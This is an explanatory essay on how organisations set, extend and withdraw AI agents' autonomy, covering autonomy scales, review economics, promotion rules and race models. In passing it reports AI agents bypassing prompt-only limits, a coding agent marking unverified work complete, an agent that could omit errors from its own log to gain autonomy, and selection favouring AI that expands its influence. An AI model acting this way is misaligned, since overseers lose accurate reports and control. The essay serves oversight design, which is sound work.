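# How organisations set and extend the autonomy granted to AI systems

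## What it means to grant an AI system autonomy

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide which of the system's actions need a person's agreement. A bank may let a system read a customer's tax documents and draft a memo, but leave every decision to staff. A software company may let one change code and run tests overnight with nobody watching. Over time, organisations widen what a system may do alone and sometimes withdraw that permission. People disagree about what drives these changes and what should drive them.

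The disagreement matters more now that many of these systems are AI agents, which are software built around a language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. An agent can send a payment, edit a database or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only produces text for someone to read. Organisations usually settle the question one process at a time. A process is a bounded, repeated piece of work, such as paying invoices or merging code changes. An extension is a decision to let a system do more of a process without human approval. A withdrawal is a decision or automatic rule that takes autonomy back.

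### Autonomy and capability

An AI system's autonomy in a given deployment is the extent to which it acts without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, except that its "user" may be another AI system. Defining autonomy by human involvement is more useful to an organisation that has to answer for what its software does, because an agent supervised only by another agent has no person watching it.

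Capability is what a system can do when tested. The central claim of Feng and colleagues is that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system without changing its capability. A system with excellent test scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. As an example of a system with modest capability and a great deal of autonomy, they describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs in the background and works through large volumes of sums without supervision.

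People often confuse autonomy with the range of actions available to a system, which Feng and colleagues call agency. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this range the action-space. A coding agent illustrates the difference. A version that can freely search and read any file but cannot write to any has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. Another version that can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a much larger action-space and less autonomy.

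Writers on the subject do not always distinguish autonomy from capability. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers measure agents and found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions of agentic AI persistently conflate what a model can do with how developers have built the system around it. The distinction matters in practice because a new model that scores higher on a benchmark is more capable than the old one but has the same autonomy until somebody changes a setting. Whether the higher score justifies that change is a separate question, and much of the dispute is about it.

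Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy directly, which they call assisted evaluation. The tester picks a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the run with a user who may approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. The method is sensible, but it measures how much autonomy a system could handle at a chosen standard of success, which is arguably not autonomy as they define it. Both the standard and the autonomy the system actually has depend on the people who deploy it.

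### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank agents by what the user still has to do. They illustrate their five levels with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, keeping the model and tools the same at each level.

At the lowest level, the user is an *operator* who plans the research, opens the browser and finds the data, while the agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* divides the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A *consultant* offers preferences and expertise when asked, while the agent plans and does most of the work; the user can pause the agent and request changes but cannot take over directly. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent for a consequential action. An *observer*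 can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this last level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

The label "approver" can mislead because the word ordinarily fits someone who signs off every action. On this scale, someone who signs off every action is near the bottom, close to the operator. IMDA adapted the scale into four degrees and puts approval of every action at the lowest degree.

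The idea of levels comes from older research on automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers share control of remote underwater vehicles, and their ten-level scale became a standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four types of automation, from gathering information to carrying out an action, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

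For an organisation, the most useful distinction in these scales is when a person gets involved. Under prior approval, a person must agree before the system's action takes effect. Under later review, a person checks all or a sample of the actions afterwards. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's human factors standard, describes an arrangement between the two, in which the system gives the user a limited time to veto an action and otherwise goes ahead. The four-level scale in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) has a similar step, "human-on-the-loop", where the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it. Prior approval can prevent mistakes that later review would only find afterwards. Finding a mistake afterwards is tolerable if a meeting was booked on the wrong day, but much less so if money was sent to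 a fraudster.

### Ten thousand invoices

A hypothetical firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Clerks compare each one with the purchase order and the delivery record, then release the payment or query it. The firm acquires an AI system that can do this work and moves it through four stages. In this example, 300 invoices a month are odd enough for the system to refer them to a person, and the firm's review sample is 500.

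| Stage | What the system does | What the person does | Invoices a person examines each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Reaches a decision on every invoice, with no effect on payments | Processes every invoice as before; the firm compares the two sets of decisions | 10,000 |
| Prior approval | Prepares every payment | Accepts or refuses each payment before the money leaves | 10,000 |
| Later review of a sample | Pays 9,700 invoices and refers 300 | Settles the 300 and checks 500 of the paid ones afterwards | 800 |
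| Exceptions only | Pays 9,700 invoices and refers 300 | Settles the 300 | 300 |

In shadow mode the system has no autonomy. The firm risks no money and learns how often the system agrees with the clerks on real invoices, but a disagreement does not show whether the system or the clerk was wrong.

When an AI system needs prior approval for each invoice, the clerk handles as many invoices as before but now has to keep checking proposed answers that are nearly always correct. People who approve many actions tend to stop examining them, a tendency known as approval fatigue, so prior approval may provide less protection than expected.

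The large change comes with later review. No person looks at 9,200 of the month's payments, and when the sample turns up a mistake, the firm has already paid the money. Later review doesn't prevent these mistakes, but it lets the firm estimate how common they are. If 5 of the 500 sampled payments are wrong, then about 1 in 100 of the rest is probably wrong too.

At the last stage, the firm no longer has that estimate. The clerk still works on invoices all day, but only on those in the exceptions queue, and the firm learns of an error among the other 9,700 when a supplier complains or an auditor finds it. Much then depends on what counts as an exception. The firm can write a rule that sends a person any invoice above a set amount or with new bank details. Or it can let the system judge which invoices look doubtful, though Feng and colleagues list detecting consequential actions reliably among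 the open problems at this level. In their terms, the clerk is now an approver. Nobody in the example is only an observer, because a person still settles the hard cases.

The software can be identical at all four stages, with the same capability and the same rate of error.

### Who grants autonomy, and by what means

Sometimes a senior manager formally approves a firm's move from one stage of autonomy to the next. IMDA recommends that senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents and the limits on their access to data, and that product teams turn those limits into a design. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose practice IMDA describes, did something close to this before it used an agent to handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent handles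 about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos based these scores on the consequences of error and the feasibility of catching it, not on how often the agent had been right in the past, although it says it will reconsider some of the forbidden actions as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use.

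Under the policy, an engineer sets the agent's permissions. Access rights are the crudest control but the most dependable. An agent told in its prompt not to delete records can still delete them, unless its account lacks the right to do so. IMDA prefers this kind of account-level control because agents may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in a prompt. Spending limits work in a similar way. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, the human resources director reauthorises a payroll agent each month and caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

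Individual users extend autonomy too, often without thinking of it as a decision. CodeBuddy, the coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, reads files freely but asks before it edits them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session. Approval to run a shell command, by contrast, can be permanent for the project or the command. An engineer who grants it late on a Friday afternoon has made an extension, with no meeting and no evidence beyond the line of text on the screen. (The tool does ask again if a later command looks suspicious.)

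A product's default settings may also grant autonomy that nobody in the organisation has considered. IMDA warns that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, comes with permissive settings that organisations should tighten before use. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has an unusually explicit order of authority. Settings that the organisation manages come first, and nothing can override them. Temporary command-line choices come next, then local settings, project settings and the individual user's preferences. Administrators can also disable the mode that skips permission prompts. But if the organisation sets nothing, the starting point is whatever the user or the vendor chose, and the vendor's choice can differ between customers. For example, where a customer has applied the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Anthropic drops its built-in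 "auto" default, and sessions start in manual mode unless someone has set another.

Sampling rates are the least visible of these means. If the invoice firm cuts its monthly sample from 500 to 50, the system gains autonomy even though its permissions have not changed. The same happens, without anyone deciding it, when a tired clerk starts approving payments without reading them. IMDA suggests that organisations watch for this by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a very low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent performs well. To tell which, a firm would have to plant some errors or have a second person check the approvals.

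### Three questions and three views

Arguments about autonomy often confuse three questions: how organisations set the autonomy of their AI systems, how they should set it, and what evidence would justify granting more. For example, the invoice firm might move from prior approval to checking a sample because two clerks have resigned and it would rather not replace them. This would explain why the firm extended the system's autonomy, but it would not show that the extension was wise or what the firm would have needed to know about the system's errors to judge it safe.

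There are three main views of what does, or should, decide.

- Autonomy is, or should be, earned one process at a time as evidence of reliability builds up, ideally under a promotion rule, a condition written in advance that the evidence must meet.
- Cost and competition decide, whatever the evidence, because human review is expensive and rivals may do without it.
- Fixed limits should decide, not track records: for some actions there should be a ceiling, a limit on autonomy that no record of past success can raise.

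These views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. The claim about cost is mainly about what organisations do, while the claim about ceilings is about what they should do, so both could be true. Proof that firms cut review whenever budgets tighten would be strong evidence against the belief that autonomy is already earned in practice, but it would barely weaken the advice that it should be. The question of evidence is different because much of it is arithmetic. For example, the number of correct payments needed to show that a system errs less than once in a thousand invoices does not depend on whether the finance director asks for that evidence.

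## The view that autonomy is earned one process at a time

On this view, an organisation should extend a system's autonomy only when the system's own work supports the change. The system starts a process under close supervision and builds a track record, which is a record of how its actions in that process turned out. If the results are good, the organisation gives it more freedom in that process only, and it removes that freedom if the results are poor. Most of the view's supporters are software designers, consultants and researchers, who are mainly proposing what organisations should do.

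### The case for earned autonomy

A system's reliability differs between tasks, so a single level of trust will be wrong for some of them. The invoice system might match routine invoices to purchase orders almost perfectly and still mishandle credit notes. If the firm set one level of autonomy for all its accounts work, clerks would either waste time checking routine invoices or let mistakes through on credit notes. A high test score does not solve this problem. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that a good benchmark average does not establish that a system is equally reliable for every input or in all operating conditions.

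In *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), Philip Harris, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, argues that the evidence for extending a system's autonomy must come from the organisation's own operations and data, not from a vendor's benchmarks or averages across its other customers. He would also limit each extension to the activity that the evidence covers. For example, a system that has accurately extracted clauses from standard non-disclosure agreements could handle those without review, while lawyers continue to check its work on custom agreements.

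Managers already extend autonomy to people this way. Someone checks each payment a new accounts clerk makes, and after some good months the checks become less frequent. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends managing agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, regular evaluation and a gradual introduction. The American bank BNY calls its agents "digital employees". In Fortune (2026), its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says that the bank onboards and continuously monitors them, and that accountability stays with its people. The comparison appeals partly because nobody fully understands how a language model reaches its answers, and a supervisor can judge a clerk's payments without knowing how the clerk thinks.

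Supporters also explain how to get evidence about a system that nobody has yet let act. They argue that each small step produces evidence that the previous step could not. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that does well with simulated money. Its results may show that it follows its limits and builds sensible strategies, but they show much less about how its own orders move prices or what happens when a live order is only partly filled. Only real trades can show that, so the next step should be a few small ones, closely watched and preferably reversible, so that the organisation loses little money if the agent trades badly.

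*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents gain autonomy as their record improves. Agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. The organisation then spends less on checking the agents that need it least.

### The Singapore Consensus

The view has gained broad support among AI safety researchers and developers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the results of a May meeting on AI safety in Singapore and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents contains ten principles. Under the tenth, on human oversight, organisations can relax approval requirements if agents prove reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted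 by default". Developers should use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval, instead of fixing its autonomy once. Organisations that deploy agents should match oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

Part of the reasoning is that agents now carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve one by one. Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have told American standards officials that approval fatigue is a core weakness of step-by-step approval. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down. These problems are a reason to reserve approval for the actions that need it most.

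However, the principle does not specify how good the performance must be, how long it must last or who decides. The products that Bengio and colleagues use as illustrations do not settle these questions either. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before consequential actions, needs active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declines some high-risk tasks. Nothing in that description provides for relaxing these limits as the agent's record improves, and the same is true of the approval tools from Amazon and the software company LangChain.

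Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they conclude that governance "lags behind how autonomy is granted and adjusted". They describe agents as already moving towards autonomy earned through performance, with regulation yet to catch up. There is good evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous, but a list of approval features does not establish that they are *earning* that autonomy.

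### A promotion rule, step by step

Weber and Taneja (2026) observe in *The Digital Apprentice* that existing scales describe levels of autonomy but leave out the conditions for moving between them. Their design gives each skill, which is roughly what an organisation would call a process, its own tier. The design is a finite state machine, which means that a skill is always in exactly one of four tiers and changes tier only under stated conditions.

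- **Pre-L0, observe only.** The system watches people work and produces nothing.
- **L0, sandbox.** It drafts outputs in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every one.
- **L1, draft.** It produces outputs for real use, and a person approves each before it has any outside effect. This is prior approval.
- **L2, autonomous.** It carries out the skill alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

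Moving from Pre-L0 to L0 takes only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion has to satisfy a formula. The table explains the formula's symbols and gives each an invented value for the firm with 10,000 invoices a month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Wₜ | The t-th window, a run of N consecutive outputs from one skill | 1,000 payments, so ten windows a month |
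| c(x) | 1 if a person had to correct output x, otherwise 0 | 1 if the clerk changes or refuses a payment |
| ρ(Wₜ) | The correction rate: the sum of c(x) over the window, divided by the number of outputs in it | 9 corrections in 1,000 payments is 0.9% |
| k | How many windows back to look for comparison | 3 |
| τ_corr | The highest correction rate that allows promotion | 1% |
| Q(x) | A quality score for output x, if the organisation has a validated scorer | A score from 0 to 1 from a separate checking program |
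| τ | The lowest acceptable score | 0.9 |
| p | The share of outputs that must reach τ | 98% |
| H_auth | 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, otherwise 0 | The finance manager's signed entry |

A skill moves up one tier if, and only if, all four of these conditions hold:

1. ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), so people are correcting a smaller share of outputs than they did k windows ago.
2. ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, so the remaining share is small.
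3. At least a share p of the outputs in the window have Q(x) ≥ τ. Organisations without a validated scorer skip this condition.
4. H_auth = 1.

The last condition means that the system cannot gain autonomy without a person's approval. The finance manager can refuse even when the system's record is excellent, and if the manager agrees, the firm knows who agreed and when. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) also requires a person to explicitly approve and document every increase in autonomy.

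Withdrawal needs no such approval. The skill drops back automatically if the correction rate rises above a threshold, ρ_demote, or if the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds a limit, u_max. To return, it must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary withdrawal takes up some hours of clerks' time, whereas an overdue one loses the firm money it may never recover.

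Other designs also make autonomy slower to gain than to lose. In the simulated policy of *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's readiness score is half its trust rating plus three-tenths of its stability rating, minus a fifth of its risk rating. The agent rises a level only if its score exceeds the top of its current band by 0.05 on three consecutive observations, but a single fall of 0.10 is enough to restrict it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, withdraws autonomy for one category of incident at a time, so an agent that starts failing at one kind of repair keeps its autonomy for the others.

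### The invoice firm applies the rule

Suppose the invoice system is at L1, where the clerk approves every payment, and the clerk corrects 60, 45, 30, 12 and 9 payments in the first five windows of 1,000. The correction rate in the fourth window is 1.2 per cent, which is much lower than in the first but still above the limit of 1 per cent. In the fifth window it is 0.9 per cent, which is within the limit and well below the 4.5 per cent of three windows earlier. If at least 980 of the payments in the fifth window also score 0.9 or more, the only remaining requirement is the finance manager's authorisation. The firm has reached this point in about two weeks. The formula doesn't settle whether that is long enough, which is a statistical question for whoever chooses N.

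The example exposes an oddity in the first condition. A system that needed no corrections from the first day could never be promoted, because its correction rate could not fall any further. A system with a steady true rate of 0.9 per cent would have slightly less than an even chance of passing by luck in each window, and would soon pass because the firm keeps checking. The condition makes sense for a system that starts badly and learns. A firm that buys a system already good at the job would do better to drop the first condition and rely on the second.

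A more serious difficulty arises after promotion. The correction rate rises only when a person notices a mistake, and at L2 people check few of the outputs. Suppose the firm now reviews 500 of its 10,000 monthly payments, has set ρ_demote at 2 per cent, and the system starts getting 4 per cent of payments wrong. The reviewers find about 20 errors, which is 4 per cent of the payments they checked and enough for the firm to withdraw autonomy. But a literal reading of the formula requires dividing by all 10,000 outputs, which gives 0.2 per cent and does not trigger withdrawal. The firm must therefore calculate the rate from checked payments only, and it must keep checking some. If it reviews only exceptions, automatic withdrawal depends almost entirely on the quality scorer and the uncertainty limit.

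Weber and Taneja do address a related weakness, that rubber-stamping also lowers the correction rate, and recommend testing reviewers periodically with planted errors. If the clerk caught only 12 of 20 planted errors, the firm should suspect that the true error rate in the fifth window was nearer 1.5 per cent than 0.9, and postpone the promotion.

Nobody has yet shown that the rule works. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model scored another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had guidance on a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then recovered after the software changed how it generated answers. The pilot suggests that software can detect and correct some kinds of decline. But it included no promotions or withdrawals, and Weber and Taneja give a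 value for only one of the rule's thresholds, k, which they set at 3.

### Evidence from outside the agent

A correction rate is also a poor measure if people accept an agent's word that a job is finished. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied this in software development. The two Intel engineers analysed 45 working sessions in which one developer used a coding agent between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit, with a plausible range of 17 to 36 per cent. The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do lists as complete after making edits, and for 186 of them nothing had tested the work in between. (The developer may have tested some of it by hand, which the logs would not show.)

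The proposed promotion rule treats the agent's report as a claim and requires separate proof, such as a test or a run of the edited program. Each class of task has five levels of autonomy. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and at L1 it edits files with a person's approval. At L2 it can hand back work without approval at each step, as long as it has proof for each claim or flags the claim as unproved, and no passwords or keys leak into the records. At L3 several agents can build on one another's work while people audit samples, and there must be a trace of which agent produced each file. At L4 the agent merges and deploys code within a set policy, with a signed record of origin for everything it produces. An agent automatically loses its level if a measure later crosses its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade.

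The proposed target for L3 is that at least 95 per cent of completed claims have proof. In this developer's 45 sessions, the figure was 42.2 per cent. Khan and Kumar K S have built the software that records the evidence but not the part that would grant or withdraw levels. Their prototype also detects only whether a check ran, not whether the work passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. They rightly put fixing this at the top of their list of improvements.

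Shajari's design goes further in preventing the agent from judging its own record. The organisation sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and at any moment the agent holds some part of the authority below it. The agent may ask for more, supported by the logged results of its work, but it cannot decide whether that evidence is sufficient or raise its own ceiling. Evidence should come from sources the agent does not control, such as protected logs, hidden tests, risk software and human reviewers. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement and explains that evidence requirements provide no security if the agent can manufacture the evidence. For example, an invoice system that kept its own error log could gain more autonomy by omitting errors.

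In Shajari's scheme, evidence supports an agent's authority only while it is both valid (authentic and unexpired) and applicable (the conditions it depends on still hold). A genuine test of last year's model, for example, may not apply to this year's. Before any change that would let the agent take even one consequential action it could not take already, the evidence must satisfy the organisation's promotion policy, judged against the system as it will be after the change. Satisfying the policy is necessary but not sufficient, since other conditions may still prevent promotion.

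Shajari tested parts of this with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same while the market moved into conditions its earlier evaluation had not covered. The agent had been allowed to place live orders of up to $10,000, but now it could only propose simulated trades of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. Its original authority was restored when the market returned to normal. In another test, two organisations had the same evidence but different policies. After the same change, one ended live trading and the other allowed it to continue with orders of up to $5,000. Evidence of an agent's reliability therefore does not settle how much autonomy it should have, because that also depends on how much risk the organisation will accept.

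These tests cover withdrawal and recovery. Shajari states that they do not show authority expanding gradually from a low starting point, which is the central promise of earned autonomy.

### What a promotion rule should require

Besides accuracy, Harris's six conditions for IDC include enough real transactions for statistical significance, no serious corrections during the period, a complete audit trail, reasons that reviewers can evaluate and an extension no wider than the activity tested. Together with the designs above, these conditions suggest seven criteria for a promotion rule.

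A rule would naturally start with the *error rate*, which indicates how many mistakes to expect once people stop checking. But the error rate treats all mistakes alike, so the rule also needs to consider the *worst-case severity*. Harris imagines a system that handled 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days. Staff modified 15 of them, making only small adjustments, and he would count that 98.8 per cent agreement as a good record. If one of the 15 had been a large payment to a fraudster, the agreement rate would be the same, but the system would fail his test.

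*Reversibility* matters because a mistake that someone can undo does little harm beyond the time it takes to undo. Harris asks vendors to assure customers that people can reclaim control at any time and that every autonomous action is reversible. The second promise is much harder to keep. In seconds, the firm can withdraw the system's permission to pay invoices, but it may never recover money the system has already sent.

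The harm also depends on how quickly the firm detects errors. If 1 per cent of the 9,700 invoices that the system pays on its own each month are wrong, the firm makes 97 bad payments. A check the next morning would leave three or four to recover, while a quarterly audit would leave about 290. Shajari notes that an agent keeps its old authority until the monitoring software detects a change, so slow monitoring weakens any rule for automatic withdrawal.

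A system that flags uncertain cases for review can be safe with a higher underlying error rate, provided it flags the cases it would otherwise get wrong. *The Digital Apprentice* proposes a version of this with its uncertainty limit. Harris would also have the system list the situations its record does not cover, such as a kind of payment fraud it has never encountered, before anyone extends its autonomy.

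The last two criteria concern the organisation. A *named accountable person* has a reason to read the evidence carefully, unlike the software. An *expiry date* forces the organisation to review the permission even if nobody has noticed a problem. Records become outdated as suppliers change and fraudsters adapt, and a permission with no end date tends to outlast the reasons for it. Harris suggests trial periods of 30 days for reconciling accounts at the end of a financial period, 60 for classifying IT incidents and 90 for screening job applications.

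Few of these criteria have much testing behind them.

| Criterion | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Khan and Kumar K S measured how often one developer's agent left work unproved; none of the designs has a tested threshold for promotion |
| Worst-case severity | Proposed only |
| Reversibility | Proposed only |
| Speed of detection | Shajari tested the response to changes that the software had registered, not how soon it would notice them |
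| Knowing when to ask for help | Proposed only, as a trigger for withdrawal or a condition of promotion |
| Named accountable person | Some organisations, such as BNY, keep people accountable for their agents; the designs do not test whether this improves decisions |
| Expiry date | In use at Terminal 3, which reauthorises its payroll agent monthly; the effect is untested |

The criteria may still be right despite these gaps. Several are ordinary practice in finance and security, and an organisation can reasonably name someone responsible for a payment system without waiting for an experiment. But an organisation that adopts a promotion rule today is choosing its thresholds largely by judgement, and a precise formula does not mean the rule has been tested.

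### Does the employee analogy fail?

Critics object that AI systems differ from new employees in the ways that matter most. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new discount terms gets only their own invoices wrong, but an AI system repeats the mistake on every invoice from that supplier, as do its copies at every firm that uses the same model with the same instructions. Employees also change slowly, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, leaving the agent with a track record earned by a model that no longer does the work.

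Shajari, who uses the analogy, adds a third difference. Organisations can trust employees with discretion partly because employees have professional duties, careers and reputations, and may face penalties for misconduct. Employees also notice unusual situations and hold back. Organisations cannot assume any of this about software. As a compromise, PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* advises organisations to treat agents as counterparts in the workforce "without treating them as employees".

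Supporters can accept all of this and still keep the promotion rule. Some human safeguards have mechanical equivalents. A second clerk's signature can become an independent approval, and office procedure can become a rule that the software enforces. Where no equivalent exists, Shajari proposes basing the agent's authority on current evidence instead of presumed good character.

The reply on shared faults is less complete. Narrow extensions and automatic withdrawal limit how far a shared fault can spread, but a cap on each transaction does little, because the system can repeat a small mistake thousands of times. A cap on the total, like the one Terminal 3 places on its payroll transfer, works better. An organisation can also pool the records of copies of the same system doing the same work, and if one copy reveals a fault, it can withdraw autonomy from all of them. Neither measure helps with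 a fault that appears everywhere before anyone detects it.

Supporters say that when a system changes overnight, the old version's authority does not automatically pass to the new one. Shajari describes three options. The organisation can return the changed system to prior approval until there is new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the original evidence explicitly covered this kind of change. The first is the safest but could reduce the time the system works alone. If the invoice firm needs two months of prior approval before each promotion and its vendor replaces the model every three months, the system will work alone for only one month in three.

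Khan and Kumar K S propose reducing that burden by running old and new versions on identical tasks and comparing the results. The invoice firm could run the new model in shadow mode on last quarter's invoices, whose correct outcomes it now largely knows, before letting it handle payments. Software is easier to retest in this way than a person, because no employee could redo a quarter's work in an afternoon to show that nothing had changed.

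## The view that cost and competition decide

Every rule for granting an AI system more autonomy costs money to apply, because people must check the system's work for long enough to judge it. Some firms will stop checking sooner because the checks cost more than they save. On this view, most extensions of autonomy result from such calculations and from pressure from rivals that have already made them, and the view's best-known supporters find this alarming.

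### When a review pays for itself

Prior approval is worth its cost to a firm as long as

p × L × d > c

Here p is the share of actions the system gets wrong, L is the firm's average loss from an error that takes effect, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the invoice firm $300 on average, the clerk catches 60 per cent of errors and a review takes $3 of the clerk's time. Each review then prevents an average of p × $180 in losses, where p is the system's error rate, so reviews break even at an error rate of 3 ÷ 180, or about 1.7 per cent. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices costs $30,000 a month. If the system gets 3 per cent of them wrong, the clerk catches 180 of the 300 errors, saving $54,000. If it gets 1 per cent wrong, the clerk catches 60 of the 100 errors,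 saving $18,000, which is $12,000 less than the reviews cost.

So far this is compatible with earned autonomy, since the firm stops checking because the system makes fewer errors. But the break-even point can also move while the error rate stays the same. If rivals started paying suppliers within the hour and won better terms, for example, waiting for the clerk might now cost the firm $2 per invoice. That would raise the effective cost of a review to $5 and the break-even error rate to 2.8 per cent. A system that gets 2.5 per cent of payments wrong would no longer need approval, even though the firm had learned nothing new about its reliability.

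| Situation | Firm's loss per error | Share of errors caught | Cost per review | Review stops paying below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300 | 60% | $3 | 1.7% |
| Rivals' speed adds a delay cost | $300 | 60% | $5 | 2.8% |
| A tired clerk catches half as many errors | $300 | 30% | $3 | 3.3% |
| Outsiders bear two thirds of the loss | $100 | 60% | $3 | 5.0% |
| Delay cost and losses to outsiders together | $100 | 60% | $5 | 8.3% |

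The third row shows how approval fatigue can become a reason to abolish a check. If a firm gives its clerks too many invoices to check, they catch less, and the check then looks ineffective. A better response might be to give each clerk fewer invoices.

Losses to outsiders make the largest difference. Suppose most of the errors are underpayments to small suppliers, who have to borrow until the firm corrects them, so the firm bears only $100 of each $300 loss. At an error rate of 3 per cent, ending approval saves the firm $30,000 a month in clerks' time and costs it $18,000 in extra errors. The firm gains $12,000 while its suppliers lose $36,000. At error rates between 1.7 and 5 per cent, a firm that counts only its own losses will end approval, even though approval would be worth keeping if suppliers' losses were counted too.

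The formula is a simplification. It uses an average loss, which can hide a rare and ruinous fraud. It compares checking everything with checking nothing, although most firms could check a sample. It also leaves out what the firm learns about the system from each review.

### Races, selection and gradual loss of control

A delay cost of $2 is a mild form of competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme form, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1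 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

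s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if μ is at least e × n.

With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such rivals, the chance is 80 per cent. Surprisingly, more information increases the danger. The chance of disaster for two rivals rises to 67 per cent, whether they know only their own capabilities or each other's as well.

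The same reasoning applies to autonomy if "safety" means the share of a system's actions that people approve. Each firm drops some approvals to get ahead, its rivals do the same, and they all end up with less review, each with the same chance of winning as before.

But the model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize, that cutting safety always increases speed, and that no customer or regulator punishes a careless team before the race ends. These assumptions fit AI developers, some of whom believe that being first matters enormously, much better than they fit accounts departments. A firm that automates its payments six months after a rival loses some money, but it stays in business and has had six months to observe the rival's mistakes. Even within the model, two competing teams take full precautions if their enmity falls to 0.5. According to UChicago Harris, the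 University of Chicago's public policy school, a newer race model suggests that a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly and carefully should cause its competitors to slow down too.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that AI agents which pursue their own interests with little regard for people may be better at persisting. This process does not require anyone to choose a level of safety, as the teams in a race do. The same logic applies to how firms supervise AI systems. If firms that check very little of what their systems do have lower costs than firms that check nearly everything, they will grow and others will copy their settings. Light supervision could become normal without any manager having concluded that the systems were reliable.

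*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls any trait "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. Under this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor is selfish if the successor happens to be harder for people to interpret.

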